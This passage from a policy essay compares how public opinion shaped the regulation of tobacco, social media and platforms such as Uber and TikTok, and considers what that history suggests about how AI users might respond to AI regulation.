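Uber's history in the United States and Denmark illustrates the difference. In American cities, the company presented itself as defending passengers against inefficient taxi monopolies. When a city proposed rules it opposed, Uber often added a tab to its app that let riders send objections to the city government at the push of a button. In Denmark, taxi companies drew attention to possible tax evasion by Uber's drivers. The largest union then commissioned comic videos about an Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law point out that the service undermines the welfare state. The videos had more than 2.4 million views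 in a country of 5.7 million people, and the unions won. Danish riders presumably liked cheap rides as much as American riders did, but the campaign appealed to them as taxpayers.

Where users vote also matters. Airbnb's guests come from elsewhere, so they can't vote against a mayor who restricts short-term rentals, and many cities have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. AI companies are closer to Uber in this respect, because their users vote in every congressional district.

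TikTok tested the theory in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. A message in the app urged users to call their representatives. According to Platformer's *A new TikTok ban gains steam*, one journalist found he had to press the call button or restart the app to close the message, though TikTok said users could close it. Calls flooded congressional offices. A House committee still advanced the bill unanimously, as Semafor's *TikTok campaign against ban backfires* (2024) reported. Some staff members dismissed the callers as pranksters or teenagers who spent all day on the app, according to Techdirt's *When Viral Advocacy Fails*, and the committee's chair thought the campaign had only exposed TikTok's power to manipulate people. Within a week, the House had passed the bill by 352 votes to 65, Fortune (2024) reported, even though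 TikTok had more than 150 million American users.

Culpepper and Thelen can explain this defeat, since Congress treated the bill as a matter of national security, which concerns people as citizens. But their theory would be more convincing if it could predict whether voters and legislators will think as citizens or as consumers. Culpepper and Thelen acknowledge that the cases are too recent for a systematic test. The callers may also have been unrepresentative of TikTok's users. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues eight months earlier, most of the student users would have paid to have everyone leave the platform.

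The theory relies on people liking platform companies as well as depending on them. When Culpepper and Thelen wrote, platform companies were five of the top six brands in YouGov's global ranking. But in July 2026, Navigator Research polled people in closely contested congressional districts and found that 23% viewed AI companies favourably and 65% unfavourably. An AI company that asked its users for help might still get it from those who depend on its product, but it could not count on much goodwill.

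### What smokers think of rules on tobacco

The longest record of users' views on regulation comes from smokers. Moore, Borland and colleagues (2012), in *Support for tobacco control interventions*, analysed interviews with 5,887 smokers in four countries from 2007 and 2008. The shares in favour of each rule were as follows:

| Rule | United States | Canada | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
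| Reduce nicotine to make cigarettes less addictive | 71% | 75% | 81% | 80% |
| Stop companies promoting cigarettes at all | 67% | 81% | 85% | 86% |
| Regulate tobacco products more tightly | 48% | 54% | 60% | 60% |
| Sue companies to recover health costs | 36% | 46% | 40% | 46% |
| Limit the number of places that sell cigarettes | 34% | 48% | 43% | 49% |
| Require plain packets | 24% | 38% | 28% | 36% |
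| Ban tobacco completely | 20% | 29% | 26% | 35% |

Smokers supported restricting how tobacco companies attract customers. Support was much lower for rules that a smoker would notice at the shop, and lowest for a ban. Their resistance to plain packets seems odd, since the packet is also a form of advertising. The researchers suggest that smokers identify with their brand's image and have come to see the packet as part of what they are buying.

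The high support for cutting nicotine looks like an exception, but Moore and colleagues doubt that smokers understood the question. Nicotine is the main reason people smoke, so removing it would amount to an undeclared ban. Moore and colleagues also warn that support could disappear quickly if a rule caused smokers real discomfort. However, smokers generally support smoke-free policies, even though these policies inconvenience them.

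The most dependent smokers were less supportive of regulation, although Fong and colleagues had found more regret among people who felt addicted. But smokers who had recently gone without household essentials because they spent the money on cigarettes were more supportive of regulating the industry. They were probably more inclined than other smokers to blame the product for their difficulties.

Support for tobacco rules was lowest among smokers in the United States, where the federal government had done the least to regulate tobacco. People may come to like rules after living with them, or Americans may be more suspicious of government. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right. Most American smokers who did not support a rule opposed it rather than being undecided. *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, which covers a 2009 survey, found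 33% in favour of limiting the places that sell cigarettes and 65% against.

More recent British figures show much milder opposition when the burden falls on business. In a 2022 survey by the anti-smoking charity ASH, reported in its *Public support for Government action on tobacco*, half of smokers supported making manufacturers pay a levy to help people quit, and 16% opposed it. 65% supported licences that sellers could lose for repeatedly selling to children.

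### What AI users think of rules on AI

AI users differ less from the general public over regulating AI than smokers do over regulating smoking. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of frequent users (62%) and of people who said they loved the technology (57%) also wanted more.

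Frequent users of AI were more likely to be hopeful than anxious about it (40% against 26%), while people who rarely or never used it were far more likely to be anxious. Many people who like AI therefore also want more rules on it, which suggests that satisfied users don't automatically defend a product. They may think about AI as drivers think about cars, which they enjoy and also expect the government to inspect.

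However, the question did not name a particular rule or mention any drawbacks of regulation. It resembles asking smokers whether the government should regulate tobacco more tightly. Moore and colleagues learned little from that question about how smokers would respond to plain packets. An earlier Ipsos poll, *How do Americans feel about Generative AI?*, suggests where support might end. It found that Americans in 2023 favoured some regulation, such as requiring companies to disclose AI-made content, but most did not want the government to ban or limit AI. Far fewer people used chatbots then, so most respondents would have lost nothing under a limit.

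Americans also care who does the regulating. When Navigator Research let people choose up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts outside government and industry, and 33% chose a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. Only 21% chose AI companies. A user who wants more regulation might therefore oppose a bill that leaves companies to check themselves.

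### Which reason fits AI, and what happens when a rule costs something

Usefulness is the best explanation for most AI use. A chatbot explains a tax form equally well whether or not the user's friends use it, so the social pressure that keeps students on TikTok is mostly absent. Addiction seems less important than it is for cigarettes. The 39% of users who told Rainie and Anderson that they were growing too dependent on AI for answers are a warning sign, but that share is far below the 90% of smokers who regret starting. Resignation probably better explains why people tolerate what AI companies do with their data than why they use AI.

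There may still be a collective trap at work and in education, where people compete. The employees who told the Melbourne and KPMG researchers that they would be left behind without AI may be in such a trap. A student whose classmates all polish their essays with a chatbot may do the same just to keep up, even if she would rather nobody did. In Bursztyn and colleagues' terms, *u*(0, *X*) is negative for her because other people's use lowers her relative position. Their study did not test chatbots, so the size of any such trap is a guess. But it would explain why the same person might want a strict ban in the classroom and no restrictions at home.

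If AI users behave like smokers, their support for a rule will depend on whether they notice its effects. They wouldn't notice a difference if companies had to test models for dangerous abilities before release or report serious incidents to an authority. Users' support for such rules should therefore remain about as strong as smokers' support for banning cigarette promotion. Delaying a new model would affect users more, though most people don't much miss a product they have never had.

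People may react differently to a rule that takes away something they already rely on. If a law stopped chatbots from answering medical questions, the uninsured woman in North Carolina would lose a service that may have saved her the price of an appointment. She could want AI regulated and still be furious about this law. AI companies could also do what Uber did and put a complaint button in front of every user. They would have a much better chance of success than TikTok had, because their users would be defending something practical and the companies are not Chinese-owned. Support for safety rules is probably most fragile where the dangerous ability and the useful one are hard to separate. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an attacker, but also a small business fixing its website, and a rule that removed the ability would take it from both.

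## What happened with tobacco?

Tobacco shows that a product many people use but distrust can end up strongly regulated, though this can take decades. In 1954, 45% of American adults had smoked in the past week, the highest figure in the long series in Gallup's *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Supports Public Smoking Ban* (2011). In the same year, 70% of adults thought smoking was harmful, so at least 15% must have smoked despite believing this. Congress did not give a federal agency authority over cigarettes themselves until 2009, 55 years later.

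By then only about one adult in five smoked, and the share has kept falling. Brenan (2026), in *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*, reported 11%. A government survey described in ABC News' *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all-time low* (2026) found 9% for 2025, but it counted as smokers only people who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives and still smoked.

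### Hearing about the danger and believing it

Fifteen US states had banned cigarettes in the early twentieth century, largely because reformers thought smoking corrupted the young. The spread of smoking undid these bans. Soldiers took up cigarettes in large numbers during the First World War, the movement faded, and Kansas repealed the last ban in the late 1920s (Marshall 2014, *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*).

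Studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. In two Gallup polls in 1954, 82% and 90% of Americans had heard reports that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% believed it, according to Duch, Tedin and Williams (2018), in *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking*. When Gallup asked which illnesses smoking caused, 7% mentioned any kind of cancer, while most named coughs, nerves and tiredness. So most of the 70% who considered smoking harmful were worried about minor ailments.

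In December 1953, cigarette company executives met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton and agreed on a joint strategy, described in the Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014). They published a statement in newspapers across the country promising to protect public health, and set up a research committee whose scientific head publicly doubted the evidence that smoking causes disease. Cigarette sales per adult fell in 1953 and 1954, then rose to a peak of about 4,400 cigarettes a year in the early 1960s.

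### A warning label that protected the companies

In January 1964 a committee of ten scientists, appointed by the Surgeon General (the federal government's chief spokesman on public health), concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. About 40% of adults smoked at the time, including 53% of men. The committee had done no new research. Its authority came from how its members were chosen. The tobacco industry and health organisations could both strike names from the list of candidates, and nobody who had taken a public position on smoking could serve.

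The report changed some minds. Belief that smoking causes lung cancer rose from 53% in July 1963 to 62% in March 1964, though it did not reach 81% until 1977. But most Americans already wanted a warning label before the report came out. In an industry poll taken the day before its release, 65% favoured a label and 22% opposed it. A few days later the figures were 72% and 21%, and after six weeks they were 64% and 25%. The report probably had its main political effect on officials, by giving them a respectable reason to act.

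The Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising, first planned to require health warnings in advertisements as well as on packets. Congress intervened by passing the Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965. The act required packets to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health", which was much weaker than the committee's conclusion. It also barred the commission from regulating cigarette advertising for four years, and barred states and cities from requiring any other health warning on packets. A 1969 law also stopped states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds.

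This is pre-emption, which is why the industry could accept the label. Observers at the time thought the companies had accepted a warning in exchange for a halt to other regulation. Historians have since found that the companies used their connections in government to keep both the bill and the warning weak. The law was not strong regulation, because it hardly affected what the companies made or how they sold it. Measured by polls, it would still have counted as a victory for public opinion, since most people wanted a label and got one.

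But Congress had left a gap. In 1967 John Banzhaf, a young consumer lawyer, persuaded the Federal Communications Commission that its rule on giving airtime to both sides of a controversy also applied to cigarette advertisements. Television networks had to broadcast anti-smoking messages for free, and in 1968 the three main networks showed 1,300 of them. Annual cigarette sales per adult fell from 4,197 in 1966 to 3,969 in 1970.

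Congress then banned cigarette advertising on radio and television from January 1971. This was the first strong federal regulation of cigarettes, judged by whether it changed how companies sell, but it may have helped the industry in the short run. Once the cigarette advertisements stopped, broadcasters no longer had to show the anti-smoking messages in response, and sales rose again for a time. The five largest companies increased their spending on magazine advertising from $62 million in 1970 to $152 million in 1976. Major magazines, which now depended more on tobacco advertising, cut their coverage of smoking and health by 65% in the years after the ban. Sales per adult did not begin their unbroken decline until 1973.

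### Other people's smoke

Until the 1970s, politicians mostly treated smoking as the smoker's own business. The health secretary who oversaw the 1964 report said it was not the federal government's role to tell citizens to stop smoking. That argument did not apply to people who had never chosen to smoke but had to sit in a smoky office or plane.

In the early 1970s non-smokers formed local groups, such as Group Against Smoking Pollution, and borrowed the language of the civil rights and environmental movements. In 1973 federal regulators ordered airlines to seat smokers separately, and Arizona became the first state to restrict smoking in some public places. Minnesota required no-smoking areas in buildings open to the public in 1975, and Berkeley, California, limited smoking in restaurants in 1977. The federal pre-emption clauses covered packets and advertising, not where people smoked, so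 they could not block these restrictions.

There was no proof yet that second-hand smoke harmed adults. Non-smokers mainly found the smoke unpleasant, but they also suspected that it was bad for them. That suspicion was enough to get them separate sections, because these inconvenienced smokers little. About four in ten adults still smoked (in 1974, 41% had bought cigarettes in the past week, according to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*), but support for restrictions was growing even among smokers. In government surveys, the share of smokers who thought smoking should be allowed in fewer places rose from 34% in 1964 to 51% in 1975, while the share among people who had never smoked rose from 68% to 82%.

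The tobacco industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, hired the Roper polling organisation to survey the public every two years. SourceWatch's *Public favors smoking restrictions* quotes a 1977 summary from the files of the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds. According to the summary, eight in ten people, and almost as high a share of smokers, wanted separate smoking sections on trains, planes and buses and in theatres. Support for separate sections in restaurants had grown from 50% to 57% in two years.

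Roper's 1978 report to the institute found that nearly six in ten Americans believed smoking endangered the health of non-smokers, a sharp rise in four years. Almost half of smokers agreed. Roper called this the most dangerous development yet for the industry's survival. People might think smokers were free to harm themselves, but not to harm others. Roper advised the industry to find and publicise credible medical evidence that second-hand smoke was harmless.

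Few non-smokers confronted smokers at the time. In the 1978 survey, 6% would ask a person smoking indoors to stop, while 42% would try to move away. A pollster looking for open conflict would have found little, even though most of the public already held the belief Roper feared. A law would spare non-smokers from having to confront smokers themselves.

Roper was right about the danger. In 1981 a large Japanese study found more lung cancer among women married to smokers. The industry tried to discredit the study by arranging critical letters to the journal, paying for rival research and buying newspaper advertisements. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers, and that separate sections in the same air space do not eliminate exposure. The second conclusion mattered as much as the first because it removed the case for separate sections,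 the compromise most people preferred. The number of communities with laws against smoking in public almost quadrupled between 1985 and 1988, to more than 300. Congress banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights in 1990.

### Documents and lawsuits

Smokers had sued tobacco companies for decades and lost. Juries tended to hold smokers responsible for choosing to smoke, and the companies could point to the warning on the packet. But a lawsuit filed in 1983 on behalf of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, revealed some internal papers suggesting that the industry had conspired to hide the dangers.

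In the 1990s, an employee of a law firm that worked for the industry leaked documents exposing more of the companies' misconduct. At a congressional hearing in 1994, seven tobacco chief executives swore that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Probably few viewers believed them. Between 1993 and 1998, almost every state sued the companies to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Individual smokers had lost in court because they had chosen to smoke, but that objection did not apply to a state's taxpayers. Minnesota's lawsuit also forced the companies to hand over millions of pages of internal records.

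The cases ended in separate settlements with four states and, in 1998, a Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, take down their billboards, stop selling merchandise with cigarette brand names and limit sponsorship. Congress had tried and failed to pass a law with many of the same provisions. By then, about a quarter of adults smoked.

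State governments spent much of the money from the lawsuits on things other than tobacco control, and only a few ever funded it at the level federal health officials recommended. The lawsuits did more to change the industry's reputation and marketing than to pay for prevention.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had never given the agency that authority, although the public supported FDA regulation by 69% to 25%. Congress granted the authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which Philip Morris, the market leader, supported. The agency can now set standards for what goes into a cigarette, but it cannot ban cigarettes or reduce their nicotine to zero.

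Even mature regulation can be weakened. ABC News reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration had eliminated the federal office on smoking and health and its advertising campaign featuring former smokers. The cuts came as smoking reached its lowest recorded level.

### Did opinion lead the law or follow it?

Gallup's best-known figures suggest that smoke-free laws came before majority support for them. The share of Americans who wanted smoking in all public places made "totally illegal" was 39% in 2001, 40% in 2007 and 59% in 2011. By the time a majority agreed, 27 states already had comprehensive smoke-free laws.

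But other polls had found majorities much earlier. Marist Poll's history cites 51% support for a public smoking ban in 1976, 41% in 1982 and 55% in 1987, and describes a pendulum swinging back and forth. The questions, more than the public, were probably what changed:

| Year | What the pollster asked | Support for a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Choose between a total ban in places such as trains, restaurants and offices, separate sections, and no restrictions | 16% (68% chose sections) |
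| 1987 | Favour or oppose "a complete ban on smoking in all public places" | 55% |
| 2001 | Should smoking in all public places be made "totally illegal"? | 39% |
| 2004 | Favour or oppose a state ban in all workplaces, restaurants and bars | 58% |
| 2007 | "Totally illegal" in all public places | 40% |
| 2011 | "Totally illegal" in all public places | 59% |

The 1987 and 2001 questions were worded differently, so the 16-point difference between their results does not mean support fell by that much. "Totally illegal" sounds harsher than a ban, and "all public places" could include parks and pavements. When Gallup repeated a question with the same wording, support rose. Between 1987 and 2005, the share who preferred a total ban in restaurants to separate sections grew from 17% to 54%, and the share who wanted a total ban in workplaces grew from 17% to 41%.

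The 2004 question matters most here because it described roughly what states were passing. Gallup found majority support for that kind of ban seven years before a majority wanted public smoking made "totally illegal", so the 2001–2011 series exaggerates how far legislators were ahead of public opinion. Voters were willing to accept a ban, even if many of them would have chosen separate sections from a longer list of options. In 2005, when people were given that list, only 29% wanted to ban smoking in bars.

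Public support probably came before the early, mild rules. In 1964, nine years before Arizona's law, 52% of adults already thought that people should be allowed to smoke in fewer places. As the rules became stricter, the laws themselves helped to increase public support for restrictions. Moore (2005) noted in *Increased Support for Smoking Bans in Public Places* that the public had not suddenly become more worried about second-hand smoke, which most people had considered harmful since the mid-1990s. State and local restrictions had changed what people were used to.

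The political scientist Julianna Pacheco has found evidence that public opinion affects smoking bans and that bans affect public opinion. Her work, described in the University of Michigan's *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012), shows that people living closer to a state with a smoking ban were more likely to support one, and that politicians in their own state eventually responded. Her separate study, *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, found that after a ban people thought second-hand smoke was more harmful and disliked smokers more. People who had lived under a ban for a long time were also more willing to support further restrictions.

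Together, the two findings describe a loop in which a state with unusually favourable opinion passes a ban, its neighbours see that restaurants survive, and support spreads across the border. The loop depends on states and cities being free to go first. Its effect is hard to measure exactly because opinion, laws and smoking rates all changed at the same time, as Pacheco (2011) pointed out in *Public Opinion on Smoking and Anti-Smoking Policies*. The same problem affects a much larger study of 1.5 million survey responses from 1992 to 2022, covered in Tobacco Reporter's *Study Smoking Rates Impacted by Social Norms*. States with more support for restrictions had lower smoking rates, but that could mean either that norms reduce smoking or that restrictions are easier to support where fewer people smoke.

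Smokers seem to have become more resentful as the bans spread. In Gallup's *More Smokers Feeling Harassed by Smoking Bans* (2007), the share of smokers who felt that society unjustly discriminated against them rose from 32% in 2001 to 47% in 2007. The 2007 survey included only 176 smokers, so its margin of error is eight points. If the 2001 sample was about as small, the margin on the difference is roughly 11 points, and the 15-point increase is probably real. But the 2001 figure was the lowest in the series. The share was 39% in both 1994 and 2002, and a rise from there to 47% is small enough to be chance.

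This resentment did not stop the bans. Only about a fifth of adults smoked, and 51% of smokers still thought the restrictions were justified. Many also regretted having started. Between 2003 and 2005, four in ten smokers felt discriminated against, yet the share who wanted a total ban on smoking in restaurants rose from 21% to 31%. Most of the public never wanted to outlaw smoking altogether. Support for doing so was 14% in 1990 and 19% in 2011.

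### How long each step took

The delays are easiest to compare when counted from the 1964 report, though starting from the first well-publicised cancer studies would add about a decade to each.

| Measure | Year | Years after 1964 | What moved it most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning label law | 1965 | 1 | The 1964 report, and the industry's wish to avoid stricter rules |
| Free anti-smoking messages on television | 1967 | 3 | One lawyer's petition to a regulator |
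| End of broadcast advertising | 1971 | 7 | Congress, after the free messages began to hurt sales |
| First state limits on smoking in public places | 1973 | 9 | Local campaigns by non-smokers |
| Smoking ban on short domestic flights | 1988 | 24 | Proof of harm to non-smokers |
| Master Settlement Agreement | 1998 | 34 | State lawsuits and internal documents |
| FDA authority over tobacco products | 2009 | 45 | Discredited companies, and a market leader willing to accept regulation |

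Congress took one year to pass the weakest measure, which provided information but restricted neither the cigarette nor the decision to smoke it. It took 45 years to pass controls on the cigarette itself.

Britain took the steps in a different order. Its Royal College of Physicians published a report on smoking in 1962, two years before the American one. A 1960 government pilot survey described in *Medicine and the Public* found that most people already knew about the link with lung cancer, as in the United States. Ministers ended cigarette advertising on television in 1965, six years ahead of Congress, using powers they already had over commercial broadcasters. Yet British packets carried no health warning until 1971, and then only under a voluntary agreement with the industry. England made pubs and workplaces smoke-free only in 2007, but did so nationwide, whereas Americans still depend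 on state and local laws. Public awareness was similar in the two countries, so differences in who had the power to act probably explain more of the timing than differences in opinion.

### How much did distrust contribute?

Intense distrust of the companies came too late to explain the early laws. In a 1966 government survey, more than half of smokers believed most people would not be convinced of the danger until the industry admitted it. The companies evidently still had some credibility, which is why their campaign of doubt worked. By March 1997, 92% of Americans thought tobacco companies knew smoking caused cancer even if they would not admit it, and 80% thought some companies deliberately marketed to young people. Congress had already passed the label law, the broadcast ban and the airline bans by then.

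Distrust of the tobacco industry had more effect in the 1990s, when it also became more specific. People already thought cigarettes were bad for them, and now they had evidence that executives had known about the harm and lied. That made it riskier for politicians to side with the industry, and it let state lawyers focus on the companies' deception instead of smokers' choices. In 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had broken civil racketeering law by misleading the public for decades. Litigation produced much of the distrust, so the two were not separate causes.

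*Hiding in the Shadows* describes a 1997 poll, commissioned by Philip Morris, in which 56% of smokers and 58% of non-smokers said there was too little regulation of tobacco sales and marketing. Far fewer in either group wanted more regulation of food labelling, so they weren't simply in favour of more regulation in general. Still, smokers rarely led the campaigns against tobacco. Non-smokers, health charities, lawyers and state officials did most of the work, and smokers' agreement mainly meant that the industry had fewer people to defend it.

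General public support helped too, up to a point. Marshall matched 59 proposed federal tobacco measures from the mid-1960s to 2010 with national polls. Measures succeeded 56% of the time when a majority supported them, compared with 19% when the public preferred the status quo. But measures with more than 80% support did no better than those with 51% to 80%, probably because the issue had low salience. Tobacco hardly ever appeared among the problems Americans told Gallup were the country's most important.

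Who made the decision mattered about as much as what the public thought. Federal agencies backed new restrictions in 86% of the disputes they handled, the courts in 63% and Congress in 50%. In disputes over the companies' liability for harm, which courts decided, tobacco control won two-thirds of the time whether or not a majority of the public was on its side. These differences may overstate how favourable agencies and courts were, because campaigners chose where to fight and presumably took their best cases to the friendliest officials. But they fit the history, in which Banzhaf went to a regulator and the states went to court because Congress was unlikely to help.

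The fall in the number of smokers probably explains only a small part of the rise in support for smoking bans. In Gallup's 2004 poll, 66% of non-smokers and 32% of smokers favoured a state ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars, a difference of 34 points. If neither group changed its mind, a fall in the smoking rate from 40% to 20% would raise overall support by about seven points. Between 2001 and 2011 the rate fell by only a few points, which would account for roughly one point of the 20-point rise in support for making public smoking illegal. Most of the rise came from people changing their minds. Fewer smokers also meant fewer angry customers and voters, though the decline in smoking was itself partly a result of taxes, bans and health campaigns.

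Proof that smoking kills smokers was necessary for nearly all of this, but for twenty years it led to little more than warnings and limits on advertising. Stricter measures came once campaigners could point to victims who had not chosen to smoke: non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, taxpayers who paid smokers' hospital bills, and children who recognised the cartoon camel in cigarette advertisements. Distrust of the companies made the public more willing to blame them for this harm, but it had been of little use against them while smokers were the only acknowledged victims.

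## What happened with social media?

For most of the past decade, Americans used social media more, trusted it less, and got almost no new federal rules on it. The first strong regulation of Facebook and Instagram in the United States came in August 2026, when their owner, Meta, accepted court-enforced limits on how long teenagers can use them. The limits do almost nothing for adults. State lawyers secured them after Congress had failed to pass strong rules, as happened with tobacco.

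### Use after the scandals

Pew Research Center found that 5% of American adults used social media in 2005, half in 2011 and 69% in early 2018. In 2015, 71% of adults told Pew that technology companies had a positive effect on the country, but by 2019 only 50% said so.

The best-known scandal of those years broke in March 2018, when newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people had installed. Facebook at the time let such apps collect data on users' friends as well, and it later estimated that the quiz had collected data on up to 87 million people. Within days of the first reports, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 41% of Americans trusted Facebook to obey privacy laws, compared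 with 66% for Amazon and 62% for Google.

Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, which Facebook had bought for $19 billion, urged people to delete their Facebook accounts. The slogan #DeleteFacebook spread widely, but few people seem to have followed it. Facebook reported 185 million daily users in the United States and Canada in the first quarter of 2018 and 186 million in the fourth. In Europe, the number fell from 282 million to 278 million by the autumn, then returned to 282 million by the end of the year.

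A Pew survey that summer found that 42% of adult Facebook users had taken a break of several weeks or more in the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phone. Those figures don't establish a bigger reaction to the scandal, because most of that year came before it and people who delete the app can still visit the website. In Edison Research's yearly survey of media habits, the share of Americans aged 12 and over who used Facebook fell from 67% in 2017 to 62% in 2018, but the 2018 interviews were finished before the scandal broke. A year later the share was 61%.

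In September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. In one company study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. In a *Washington Post* and Schar School poll that November, 72% of internet users said they had little or no trust in Facebook to handle their personal information responsibly.

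Social media use again held up. In Pew's surveys, 69% of adults used Facebook in 2021, 68% in 2023 and 71% in 2025, while Instagram rose from 40% to 47% and then 50%. Pew changed its survey method during this period, so small differences mean little, but users clearly did not leave in large numbers. Worldwide, Facebook lost about a million daily users at the end of 2021, its first decline. The company blamed competition from TikTok, which suggests that people who left Facebook mostly went to another social media app.

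These scandals therefore damaged trust without reducing use much. People are worse off if they leave a platform while their friends stay, as the experiment with TikTok and Instagram users showed, and many who tired of Facebook moved to Instagram, which the same company owns. The companies had little commercial reason to change. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking earlier privacy commitments, a record for a privacy case and about 7% of its revenue that year.

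### Why Congress did not pass a general law

One obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. Under it, websites are generally not liable for what their users post. Someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it, but not Facebook. Courts read the law broadly and usually dismissed lawsuits before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents. Tobacco litigation had forced the release of millions of pages of such documents, but the public did not see social media companies' documents until an employee leaked them.

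Free-speech law was another obstacle, one that tobacco regulators mostly didn't face because cigarettes aren't speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that the First Amendment protects a platform when it selects and orders posts according to its own standards. The court left open whether the same protection covers a feed based only on users' behaviour. Legislators who want to regulate feeds therefore can't be sure which rules would survive a court challenge.

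The parties also disagreed about what was wrong. Many Republicans thought the platforms removed too many posts, especially conservative ones, while many Democrats thought they removed too few lies and threats. Both could support more regulation of social media in polls and still oppose each other's bills. Privacy divided them less. In 2022 a House committee approved a national privacy bill by 53 votes to 2, but the bill stalled, partly because it would have overridden California's privacy law.

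Agreement should have been easiest on child safety. Senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, after the Haugen leak. Common Dreams (2023) reported a poll by two advocacy groups in which 87% of voters supported the bill. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never took it up.

The dispute is about a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care in their design to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and depression. If an app kept recommending extreme diet videos to a 14-year-old girl, for example, the Senate bill would require the company to show that it had taken reasonable care to prevent this. House leaders oppose the duty, which would expose companies to many negligence lawsuits. The Record's *Kids’ online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session* reports that critics fear companies would protect themselves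 by removing anything risky, including posts about being gay or eating healthily. The duty would also push platforms to check everyone's age, perhaps with identity documents or face scans.

In June 2026 the House passed its own version, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. The act replaces the duty of care with "reasonable policies" on a list of harms that includes violent threats, sexual exploitation and drug sales, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Depression and eating disorders, which drove much of the campaign, would no longer come under a duty of care. A Senate committee approved the stronger bill in August by a unanimous voice vote, and its sponsors called the House version dead on arrival, according to CT Mirror (2026). The two chambers had not agreed on a bill when Congress left for its summer recess, with few working days left before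 the session ends in January 2027.

It is hard to measure how much of this is due to lobbying. Meta spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, and in the Congressional Record a senator complains that an earlier House draft looked as if Meta had edited it. But some companies that the Kids Online Safety Act would regulate, including Snap and X, support it. Meta joined them in June 2026, according to a campaign group quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills, and a potential giveaway*. By then there were reports that the White House would package the bill with two measures Meta wanted, one of them overriding state AI laws. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) confirms that the White House and the bill's main Republican sponsor were negotiating a trade of this kind. Companies may therefore have influenced the terms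 for passing the bill more than they blocked it, and the free-speech objections would remain even without lobbying.

Josh Withrow, a researcher quoted by The Record who opposes the duty of care, argues that House leaders must have serious objections if they are willing to defy public anger. They may also be willing to defy it because they have seen that they lose few votes by doing so.

### The bills that passed

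Congress did pass several laws on social media, but they were much narrower:

| Bill | What it requires | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-trafficking exception to Section 230, 2018 | Removes the shield from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking | 388–25 | 97–2 | Law |
| TikTok divestment, 2024 | TikTok's Chinese owner must sell its US business or lose the market | 360–58 | 79–18 | Law, inside a foreign aid package |
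| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Duty of care towards minors | No vote | 91–3 | Died |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Platforms must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a request | 409–2 | Unanimous consent | Law |
| KIDS Act, 2026 | "Reasonable policies" on listed harms, and parental controls | 267–117 | No vote by August | Disputed |

The Senate passed the sex-trafficking exception four days after the Cambridge Analytica story broke, but the two were unrelated. Members of Congress had been working on the exception for months, and it did not address privacy.

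The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. The victims are easy to identify, and hardly anyone defends the images, although some civil liberties groups feared that people would abuse the removal process. A platform can comply by deleting particular images without changing its feed or its advertising, which is where Meta makes its money.

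The TikTok law demanded much more, but from a company with few allies in Washington. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 on national security grounds, and TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, until a mostly American group of investors took control of the US business in January 2026. The law changed who owns the app but did not address whether teenagers should spend hours a day on it.

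### Europe and Australia

The European Union began with privacy. Its General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights over their personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The EU adopted the regulation in 2016, so the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which broke in March 2018, can't have caused it. The regulation took effect that May. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for the way it sent Europeans' data to the United States.

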